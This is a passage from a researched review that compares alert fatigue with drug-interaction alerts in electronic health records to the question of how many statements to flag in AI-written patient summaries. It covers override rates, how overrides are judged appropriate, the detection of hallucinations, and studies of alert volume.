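# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support and how often to flag statements in AI-written patient summaries

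## Drug alerts and flagged summary statements

Clinical decision support is software inside the electronic health record that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or advice about a particular patient. Its best-known form is the drug alert, a message that appears when a doctor orders a medicine that may react badly with something the patient already takes. An alert is interruptive if the doctor must answer or dismiss it before continuing to work. Hospitals have used such alerts for more than two decades, and clinicians dismiss most of them, including some that matter. Researchers call the problem alert fatigue, a decline in proper responses caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. In its most worrying form, habitual dismissal, clinicians close an alert without weighing its content because they closed the earlier ones.

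Hospitals now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn a patient's notes or a recorded consultation into a short summary. Some of the sentences in these summaries are wrong. A second program can review the draft and flag doubtful statements for the reader to check against the record. Flags take up attention, as alerts do, so designers have to decide how many to show. Research on drug alerts is the obvious place to look for a limit, although it concerns a different kind of warning.

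### A drug alert from order to override

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. Suppose a patient there takes citalopram, an antidepressant, and the doctor orders tramadol, an opioid painkiller. Together they raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a reaction that can be fatal.

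When the doctor enters the order, the software checks tramadol against the patient's active medicines using a database of about 5,000 interaction rules. Each rule has a severity level that determines how the software responds. For a life-threatening combination (level 1), the doctor must stop one of the drugs before proceeding. For a combination likely to cause serious injury (level 2), a window opens with a recommendation and a link to further reading, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. For a milder interaction (level 3), a message appears without interrupting the doctor.

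A doctor who overrides a level 2 alert has to pick a reason from a list: they will monitor as recommended, they will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a free-text box. The software then offers the chance to order a follow-up laboratory test.

A clinician accepts an alert by doing what it recommends, which here means cancelling the order, and overrides it by continuing anyway. The override rate is the share of alerts that are overridden. It was 60% in these practices, and 89% for serious interactions in an older study that Slight and colleagues cite. An override can be clinically sound, since the doctor may know about the interaction and plan to watch for it. Only overrides that reviewers judge clinically wrong are called inappropriate.

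The number of alert windows that open depends heavily on who wrote the rules. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared how three commercial databases rate the same 107 interactions. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. A hospital that interrupted doctors only for major interactions would therefore do so for nearly four times as many of these combinations with Micromedex as with Lexicomp.

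How a system displays alerts matters as much as how it rates them. The kidney transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* also sorts its alerts into three levels, coloured red, orange and yellow, and rechecks its rules whenever a patient's medicines or laboratory values change. Its designers expected a pop-up for every matching rule to overwhelm the doctors, whose patients take many drugs at once. They therefore limited pop-ups to cases where a drug was contraindicated or its dose needed changing, and let doctors continue without responding to them.

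### A flagged summary from notes to signature

The source text for a summary may be the transcript of one consultation or the notes from a long hospital stay, but its length is usually limited. The chart summarizer from Epic, the leading US supplier of health record software, takes at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, according to a clinical trial record that Syfrah reproduces.

A language model then writes the draft. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes a generated summary that referred to a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The doctor had increased the dose because the patient tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and the repeat blood sugar test had not yet taken place, so the reason in the summary was fabricated. A sentence like this is called an unsupported statement or,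 more commonly, a hallucination, and it is hard to catch because part of it is true.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system in which a second, cheaper model compares each summary sentence with the source and labels it supported, partly supported or unsupported. The model does this five times because its answers can vary from run to run. The labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and their average is the sentence's support score. For example, if the metformin sentence received one "supported", two "partly supported" and two "unsupported" labels, its score would be 0.4.

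The system flags a sentence with a red mark if its score is at or below a threshold. It flags the metformin sentence at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. A lower threshold is stricter because it requires more evidence of error, so it produces fewer flags.

The same system looks for omissions, which are important information in the source that the summary leaves out. It scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then marks in blue those that seem both important and missing.

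The checking model's instructions determine what it counts as an error. A prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tells the model to check whether a clinician would come away from the note with a meaningfully different understanding of the patient than the transcript supports. Errors include an invented dose, or a diagnosis presented as settled when the doctor was still considering it, but not harmless rewording. The prompt requires a single yes or no for the whole note, so a clinician who sees a "yes" still has to find the error. Marking the sentence would show where it is.

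Finally, the clinician compares the marked sentences in the draft with the record, corrects any errors and signs. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician in this position the "final filter" and warns that people monitor a system poorly when it is usually right. Some summaries are never signed. Epic's chart summaries, for example, help a clinician prepare for a visit and do not enter the patient's chart, so an error in one causes harm through what the clinician remembers.

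### Counting errors and flags

A small invented example fixes the vocabulary. A model has written 1,000 summary sentences, 50 of them wrong, and a detector has flagged 120.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong sentences | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct sentences | 80 | 870 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sentences that are wrong (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Precision, which medical papers often call "positive predictive value", is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 120, or 33%). Recall, which they often call "sensitivity", is the share of wrong sentences that get a flag (40 of 50, or 80%). Flag density is the number of flags relative to the text, and it needs a unit. In this example it is 12% of sentences, or 2.4 flags per 20-sentence summary. The proportions are realistic. Across five sets of documents, Bedi and colleagues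 found 4.4% to 8.5% of sentences unsupported and flagged 8% to 24%.

The detector in the table is fairly good. It catches four in five errors and wrongly flags only 8% of correct sentences. Yet two of every three flags are false, because correct sentences outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so 8% of the correct sentences is more than four-fifths of the wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies to drug alerts, with orders in place of sentences.

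Research on how people work with automated systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which is relaxing when none does. In the table, compliance concerns the 120 flagged sentences and reliance the other 880. A clinician who stops checking flags misses the 40 errors that the detector caught. One who checks every flag but skims the rest will probably miss the 10 errors that the detector missed. The distinction is useful because, according to the review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance.

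### How common generated summaries are, and how often they are wrong

Generated text is already routine in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. About 77% used generative AI of some kind, compared with 32% in an earlier study of 2024 data, and 73% used software that drafts a note from a recorded visit. Fewer hospitals used generative AI for summaries. Discharge summaries for patients were generated at 34% of hospitals, while 33% summarized charts for nursing handoffs and 26% did so when a patient moved to another place of care. Epic reported in early 2026 that clinicians used its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. The company's count measures how often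 the feature ran, which may differ from how often anyone read the summaries closely.

Published error rates for these tools range from under 2% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers count errors.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock primary care consultations. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations, and 44% of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also classed 3.45% of the transcript sentences as omissions, a sixth of them major. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, also tested GPT-4, on 100 emergency visits, and found hallucinations in 42%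 of summaries and omissions in 47%.

Both teams used a 2023 version of the model, so its age does not explain the gap. Much of the gap arises because one rate is per sentence and the other is per summary. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in notes averaging 29 sentences each, and 54 of them came from the 25 notes of one unsuccessful experiment. If the other 137 were each in a different note, 36% of the notes would contain at least one. The real share must be somewhat lower, but rates of 1.47% per sentence and 42% per summary could describe drafts of roughly similar quality.

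Definitions account for more of the difference between the two hallucination rates. Asgari and colleagues counted as a hallucination any sentence without evidence in the transcript, including sentences that contradicted it. Williams and colleagues classed contradictions separately, as inaccuracies, and found them in 10% of summaries, perhaps including some that also had hallucinations. The hospital had also removed identifying details from the notes Williams and colleagues used, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations they categorized, the model had filled in a blank left by the removal. Most of those errors would presumably not occur with an intact chart.

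Error rates also depend on the task and on who counts the errors. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts a summary of the hospital stay, refines it, checks it for hallucinations and links each statement to its source note. Doctors received the drafts by email overnight and used some of the text in 57% of 384 discharges. In their feedback on 100 summaries, they reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and invented content in 2%. The last figure is encouraging, but a newer model, the built-in check and the method of counting could each have lowered it, and the pilot cannot separate their effects. Treating physicians giving feedback on a draft will probably notice fewer errors than paired reviewers who check it sentence by sentence.

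Some of the missing items concerned events after the overnight draft, and others were laboratory or pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A checker that compares the draft with those same notes cannot flag either kind.

Omission rates are the hardest to compare. Bedi and colleagues put them at 9.3% of sentences for radiology reports, where the summary was not much shorter than the source, and at 61% for discharge summaries that compressed the record tenfold. A summary that short has to drop a great deal, so the rate depends on who decides what was important. The coarsest method counts products with errors rather than sentences. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), from a firm that sells audits of such tools, describes a test by Ontario's Auditor General of 20 note-writing products approved for the province's doctors. All 20 produced inaccuracies, nine invented content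 and 12 recorded the wrong drug. Those results are a reason to worry about the products, but they can't be used to estimate how many sentences in a typical note are wrong.

Clinicians' own summaries contain errors as well. In the study with the metformin example, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the generated summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the text in the generated summaries and 44.8% in the physician-written ones. Yet only generated summaries have their statements flagged, and the designer decides how many flags to show.

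The rate per sentence is more useful for that choice because flags attach to sentences. At the density in the table, a clinician who reads ten 20-sentence summaries in a day sees 24 flags, 16 of them false. If clinicians dismiss most drug alerts, how many flags can a summary contain before they dismiss those too?

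## What override rates measure

### How often clinicians override interaction alerts

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), reviewed 34 studies with rates between 55% and 98%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average of 90%. Almost all the variation among those 16 reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any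 particular hospital.

Override rates differ partly because of the kind of alert and where it appears. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies covering many types of medication alert, lists override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. At one hospital in that review, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on the general wards.

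Override rates also depend on the rules that trigger the alerts. The 60% rate in the Boston practices came from a system whose managers had repeatedly revised its rules to remove false alarms. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) found a rate of 88.2% at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. They counted only the alerts that the hospital ranked as most severe. To override one, a doctor had to type a reason and confirm it with a password.

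Researchers also count overrides differently. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two papers that each cover 24,849 interaction alerts from Massachusetts outpatient clinics over three years, apparently the same alerts. One reports 14,966 overrides, the 60% that Slight and colleagues also reported. The other reports 13,766, or 55.4%, the bottom of O'Sullivan and colleagues' range.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger discrepancy in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. In a sample of 382 alerts, the computer log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not. When the team read the patients' charts, they found that many doctors had dropped an order after the alert and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Counting those cases raised the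 number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The resulting rate of 92.9% suggests that the 61.9% the team had earlier reported from logs alone was too low, though the higher rate does not describe the whole department, because the sample came from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode.

### Why clinicians override

A doctor may override an alert that is wrong, one that is correct but warns of a risk the doctor has already dealt with, or one that the doctor should have acted on. Only the third kind of override can be a failure of attention, and even then the doctor may have read the alert and misjudged it.

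The Leuven study has examples of all three. The hospital's software checked for interacting drugs ordered within seven days of each other, whether or not the patient ever took them together. Half of the 38,409 alerts concerned two blood thinners, and doctors who overrode them usually explained that one was replacing the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that the patient was on both drugs in 88 of them, about 1%, so nearly all the other alerts were wrong.

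Another third of the alerts warned about pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The interaction was often real, but doctors wrote that they were already monitoring the interval or that it was normal. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 146 of the 3,959 overrides they reviewed, either because the interval was prolonged or because nobody had recorded it while the patient was taking both drugs.

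Across all drug pairs, the pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and made a recommendation to the treating doctor in 453 (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79% of these recommendations, so in roughly 360 cases the treating doctor took a pharmacist's advice about a risk that the prescriber had dismissed when the software flagged it. These are the overrides most likely to be cases where the prescriber ignored the alert.

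The override rate for a drug pair was a poor guide to how often the pharmacists saw a need to act on an overridden alert. Doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about one group of blood thinners combined with another anticoagulant, and the same share of alerts about drugs that speed up the breakdown of another medicine. The pharmacists saw a need to act in 1.1% of the blood-thinner overrides they reviewed and in 17.8% of the overrides about faster drug breakdown.

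A doctor can override most alerts and still value the rest. In a survey of Leuven's doctors, 88% of the 173 who gave valid responses rated the alerts at least moderately useful, and nearly half remembered changing a prescription because of an alert in the previous three months. Only about one doctor in ten replied, though, and those who did may have liked the system more than their colleagues did.

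The reason doctors most often select when they override an alert is "will monitor". Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that it accounted for 33% of overrides at a Saudi hospital, and Slight and colleagues found that it accounted for 44% of the 496 overrides they examined in Boston. Slight and colleagues also checked the charts of 121 patients whose doctors had promised to monitor and whose overrides the researchers had judged appropriate, and found the monitoring in only 43. Doctors chose "other" 98 times and typed an explanation in 18 of those cases. The selected reason alone therefore doesn't show whether a doctor had a real plan or just picked the quickest way to close the window.

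### How reviewers judge overrides

A better method is to have clinicians read the chart and decide whether each override was right. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The low end matches the figure from Leuven.

A range that wide reflects the reviewers' criteria as well as the doctors' behaviour. The pharmacists in Leuven judged whether the particular patient needed action. In Boston, Slight and colleagues classed many overrides as inappropriate because of the drug pair, such as any combination that raises the risk of serotonin syndrome. By that standard, 32% of overrides were inappropriate, even though the system had relatively few false alarms. Their sample also came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may not have been typical.

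The remaining 68% of overrides were counted as appropriate before anyone checked what the doctor did next. The charts showed suitable action or another sound basis for the override in 214 cases, 43% of the total. The same overrides can therefore look mostly acceptable or mostly unacceptable, depending on whether a doctor's good intention is enough to justify an override.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, with the same 60% override rate for interactions and several of the same researchers. That study's reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68% for Slight and colleagues. The alerts probably overlapped heavily, so most of the gap must come from differences in the samples and the criteria. Small samples also widen the range of results. The lowest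 figure in that review, 0% appropriate, appears to be based on 15 overrides in one intensive care unit.

Reviewers' judgements about whether an override was appropriate have some connection with harm. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Sicker patients may account for part of that difference, but random judgements would not have produced it.

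### Why perfect responses can give a 90% override rate

Suppose a system issues 1,000 alerts and 100 of them deserve action, which is a precision of 10%. A clinician who responds perfectly accepts those 100 and overrides the other 900, for an override rate of 90%.

Much worse responses to alerts can produce the same override rate. In the table, one clinician accepts half of the valid alerts and 50 false ones. Another dismisses nine in ten alerts at random without reading them.

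| Clinician | Valid alerts accepted (of 100) | False alerts accepted (of 900) | Override rate | Share of overrides that are inappropriate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Responds perfectly | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Misses half the valid alerts | 50 | 50 | 90% | 5.6% |
| Dismisses at random | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |

The last column shows that appropriateness figures can mislead too. A clinician who reads nothing still makes the right choice in 90% of overrides, because 90% of the alerts are false. The share of valid alerts accepted distinguishes the three clinicians, at 100%, 50% and 10%.

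Results from Seoul closely resemble the middle row. Park and colleagues judged only 28 of their 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate. Doctors who responded correctly to every alert would have overridden the other 354, or 92.7%. The real doctors overrode 355, but these included 15 of the 28 valid alerts, more than half. They also followed eight alerts that they should have dismissed, and in another six cases the reviewers could not decide whether the response was right. The reviewers still rated 92.4% of all responses appropriate.

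The log in Seoul was no better a guide to which alerts were appropriate. Of the 200 alerts recorded as overridden, 14 were appropriate, as were 14 of the 182 recorded as not overridden.

Park and colleagues left out interaction alerts, and the messages they studied, mostly about doses and kidney function, did not interrupt the doctor. Agreement between their reviewers was only moderate on whether an alert was relevant and fair on whether the response was right. Only 28 alerts were valid, so changing a few verdicts would substantially change the share accepted. Precision was also below 10% in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, where reviewers found 105 of 1,799 displayed alerts (5.8%) both correct and relevant to the patient.

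The Leuven data allow a rough estimate for interaction alerts. Doctors overrode 33,888 alerts and accepted 4,521. If 3.2% of the overridden alerts deserved action, doctors dismissed about 1,070 valid alerts. That is 19% of all valid alerts if every accepted alert was valid, and more if some were not. The estimate assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical of the rest. It suggests a failure rate that is serious but far below the 88% override rate.

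### What would count as alert fatigue

Many writers nevertheless treat a high override rate as evidence of fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's primer *Alert Fatigue* cites the fact that clinicians override most warnings as evidence that fatigue is common. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes elevated override rates in its definition of fatigue.

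In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. Only one review had such criteria. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

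*Technologic Distractions (Part 1)* (Kane-Gill, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017) was the exception. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which measures a suspected cause rather than the condition itself. For future studies, it suggested combining the rate of inappropriate overrides with a separate test of mental workload or desensitization, so that an inappropriate override would count towards fatigue only if there were also signs of overload or desensitization.

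Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by changes in how clinicians respond to alerts. Researchers would first establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses, counting both justified acceptances and justified overrides. They would then track this rate over time, adjusting for other influences such as seasonal workload. A statistically significant and lasting fall from the baseline would indicate fatigue, and a larger fall would indicate more severe fatigue.

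A high override rate does not by itself show alert fatigue, because it includes appropriate overrides and has no baseline for comparison. A hospital whose doctors have overridden 90% of alerts since the first day may have attentive doctors and a bad set of alert rules. If the rate rises from 70% to 90%, the cause could be fatigue, or it could be a new drug database that issues more false alarms.

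Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a more plausible explanation if clinicians overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. In the outpatient study with the 12% figure, clinicians overrode 85% of alerts about drugs outside the approved list, 77% of allergy alerts, 60% of drug interaction alerts and 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs. Overrides of interaction alerts were among the least often appropriate. Ray and colleagues think this suggests that doctors may have underrated interactions in particular. If so, stating the danger more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

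The proposed measure is untested, and it is less sensitive to fatigue when most alerts are false. In the example with 1,000 alerts, suppose the perfect clinician becomes tired and dismisses every alert. The share of appropriate responses falls only from 100% to 90%, because dismissing the 900 false alerts is still correct, even though the share of valid alerts accepted falls from 100% to zero. Researchers would see fatigue much sooner if they tracked valid alerts separately, although they would need to review many charts to find enough of them.

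A baseline is also hard to find in a hospital that has used alerts for 20 years. If fatigue set in long ago, the current response rate may be low and stable. New staff could provide a baseline, but their responses will also change as they gain experience.

Interviews can identify causes of alert fatigue that override logs don't record. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The fatigue they described included not noticing alerts, judging them by a mental shortcut, and finding that they took too much effort to interpret. All three could be logged as the same override, but they call for different remedies.

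### Effects on patients

Interaction alerts are meant to prevent harm, so patient outcomes would be a more direct test of them than any response rate. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed the effects of interaction alerts and concluded that the alerts do not significantly improve outcomes important to patients. They also noted how little good research there is.

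*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, by Baysari, Li and colleagues, is one of the larger studies. Five Australian hospitals introduced electronic records, two with interaction alerts and three without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 charts from six months before and six months after the change. The alerts made no significant difference to the rates of harm or clinically relevant interactions.

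Only 200 of the 37,229 potential interactions the pharmacists counted, or 0.5%, hurt a patient. With so few cases spread over five hospitals and two periods, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The rarity of harm also helps explain the override rates, because a rule that flags every potential interaction will mostly interrupt doctors whose patients would have been fine. Pharmaceutical Press cites a similarly low American estimate. Alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, about one for every 700 prescriptions, and 49 of the events were potentially serious.

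The evidence on prescribing alerts of all kinds is more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Of the 11 studies that examined patient outcomes, seven found a benefit, including fewer falls and less kidney damage. Most of the 69 were weak before-and-after comparisons or time series, and few of those allowed for seasonal changes. Many tested alerts about doses or laboratory results, so their benefits may not extend to interaction alerts.

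In one randomized trial of drug-interaction alerts, nine intensive care units limited their alerts to high-risk drug pairs, and patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Bell and colleagues also credit the trial with shorter stays in intensive care. The trial is good evidence for choosing alerts carefully, but it did not compare having alerts with having none.

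Alerts can change what doctors prescribe, but interaction alerts have not been shown to benefit patients in general. Neither a high nor a low override rate is therefore clearly linked to safety. A hospital could lower the rate by deleting useless rules, which would probably do no harm, or by pressing doctors to accept more alerts, which could deprive patients of drugs they need.

### The corresponding figure for summary flags

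For an AI-written summary, the equivalent of the override rate is the share of flags after which the clinician leaves the text unchanged, either by keeping a sentence flagged as unsupported or by not adding information flagged as missing.

This unchanged share depends on precision in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 summary sentences, the detector raised 120 flags and 40 were correct. A clinician who checked every flag and made no mistakes would correct 40 sentences and leave 80 alone, so the unchanged share would be 67%. A designer who saw that figure in a usage log might wrongly conclude that the clinician was ignoring the flags.

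The log would be ambiguous in other ways too. It would look the same whether a clinician checked a flagged sentence against the record and found it correct or never checked it at all. A clinician who rewrote a flagged sentence for style would appear to have accepted the flag. Summaries that nobody edits or signs, such as Epic's chart summaries, produce no corrections to count.

The more useful figure is the share of correctly flagged errors that clinicians fix. Measuring it requires someone to review a sample of summaries and determine which flags were right. Suppose clinicians fix 36 of the 40 correctly flagged errors in the first month and 24 of 40 six months later, with equally difficult summaries and no needless edits. The share fixed has fallen from 90% to 60%, which would be a strong sign of fatigue if it lasted. The share of all flagged statements left unchanged has risen only from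 70% to 80%, and a slightly less precise detector could have caused that rise without any loss of attention.

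## How alert volume affects the response to each alert

Hospitals that want to reduce alert fatigue usually start by showing fewer alerts. They assume that clinicians have limited attention and that every extra alert leaves less of it for the others. If the same is true of flags in AI-written summaries, a false flag takes time to check and also makes the clinician a little more likely to miss the next correct one.

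It is plausible that clinicians pay more attention to each alert when they see fewer of them, but this is hard to test. A hospital that cuts its alerts usually removes the ones clinicians were dismissing anyway, so the override rate falls even if nobody pays more attention to the alerts that remain.

### Changes in mix and changes in attention

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists paying more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose they initially accepted seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. If they still accepted the same seven, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or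 86%.

This would be a change in mix, in which the hospital shows different alerts but the pharmacists treat each one as they did before. In a change in attention, people respond differently to the same alert. Only a change in attention would be evidence that surplus alerts do damage beyond the time they take up.

Adding alerts can make clinicians seem less responsive even when they act just as often for each patient. After the redesign described in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, one reminder appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so clicks per appearance fell from 60% to 14%.

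### Reminders in New York primary care

Ancker and colleagues did one of the most detailed studies of alert volume. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the software showed them 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, and they suggested care such as a flu vaccine or a routine test for a patient with diabetes. Clinicians accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders.

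The researchers calculated each clinician's acceptance rate and looked for characteristics that went with low rates. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, after the researchers adjusted for how ill the clinician's patients were and several other factors. At that rate, if clinicians with three reminders per visit accept 20%, those with four would accept 14% and those with five about 10%.

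Acceptance was also lower when more alerts were repeats. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with 10% lower acceptance of reminders. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats of reminders they had first overridden, compared with 52% of repeats of those they had first accepted.

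Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* offers some support for that choice. It found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerates a combination learns little from another warning about it.

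Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. However, visits per year are a crude measure of pressure. They reflect whether a clinician works full-time or part-time more than how rushed each appointment is, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

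The main weakness of the study is that its 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians who see more reminders with clinicians who see fewer. It does not show what would happen if the same clinician started to see more. Clinicians with many reminders may have patients with more problems competing for the same appointment, and an average count of diagnoses will capture only part of that. Ignoring reminders may also cause clinicians to see more of them, including more repeats, because a reminder about an overdue test presumably keeps returning until someone orders the test.

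Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, 91% more for each additional drug alert per visit. This fits poorly with the idea that alerts draw on a shared supply of attention. Ancker and colleagues suspect the cause is an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take. They may be right, but if an unmeasured difference can nearly double acceptance, it could also explain part of the 30% reduction.

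Even if the reduction is real, clinicians may read every reminder just as carefully but have time in a short appointment to act on only the most important. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders acts on an average of 0.60 per visit, and one who accepts 14% of four acts on 0.56, which is about the same. This explanation works less well for serious drug alerts, or for flags on wrong sentences, because every valid alert or flag needs a response.

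The drug alert data from the same study don't show whether more alerts change how often clinicians accept each one. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the median clinician accepted none, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The estimated effect of one more drug alert per visit ranged from a 56% reduction in acceptance to a fourfold increase.

Prescribers who receive more alerts of one kind may override more of them for reasons other than overload. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 alerts about drugs and kidney function overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average. But the study covered three years, so 20 alerts is about one every two months, and kidney alerts were only 2% of all the alerts these prescribers saw. Overload from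 kidney alerts is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference. The 40 prescribers with high counts may have kept ordering the same drugs for patients they knew well.

### Studies that found no link

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found no statistically significant relationship between how many alerts a physician saw and how often the physician overrode them. Over four days in a large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians saw 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the high override rate.

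Bryant and colleagues' test was weak, though. The physicians saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, or about five each over the study. For a physician with five alerts, accepting one changes the override rate by 20 percentage points. The overall override rate was also already 93%, so higher volume could not have raised it much. The comparison also seems to have used fewer data points than the 461 physicians would provide. A correlation that explains 3% of the variation would be clearly significant with 461 data points, but the reported p-value of 0.41 fits about 25. They may have grouped the physicians before comparing them.

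An influential 2006 review by Van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in her *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), also found no visible relationship between alert volume and override rates. Six of its studies reported both how often orders triggered alerts and how often clinicians overrode them. Clinicians overrode 90% of alerts in a system that produced 36 per 100 orders, 94% in one that produced 14 per 100, and 55% in one that produced 30 per 100.

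The reviewers cautioned that there may have been too few studies to show a pattern. A more basic problem is that the six systems warned about different things. One checked only doses for patients with kidney disease, while another covered allergies, duplicate drugs and several other risks. These differences would hide a moderate effect of volume. The comparison does show that volume is not the main reason some systems have much higher override rates than others.

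### A depression alert while other alerts multiplied

A better test keeps one alert the same while the number of other alerts changes. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. They followed one depression alert at UCLA's health system across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

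The alert appeared when a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. It did not interrupt the physician, so it was as easy to ignore as a mark in a summary. It offered buttons for adding a diagnosis, opening further guidance, or recording that the patient was already in treatment, had declined it or had a referral. The researchers counted a click on any of these buttons as a response. Almost every patient fitted one of the options, so failing to respond is more likely to be a lapse than overriding a drug alert typically is.

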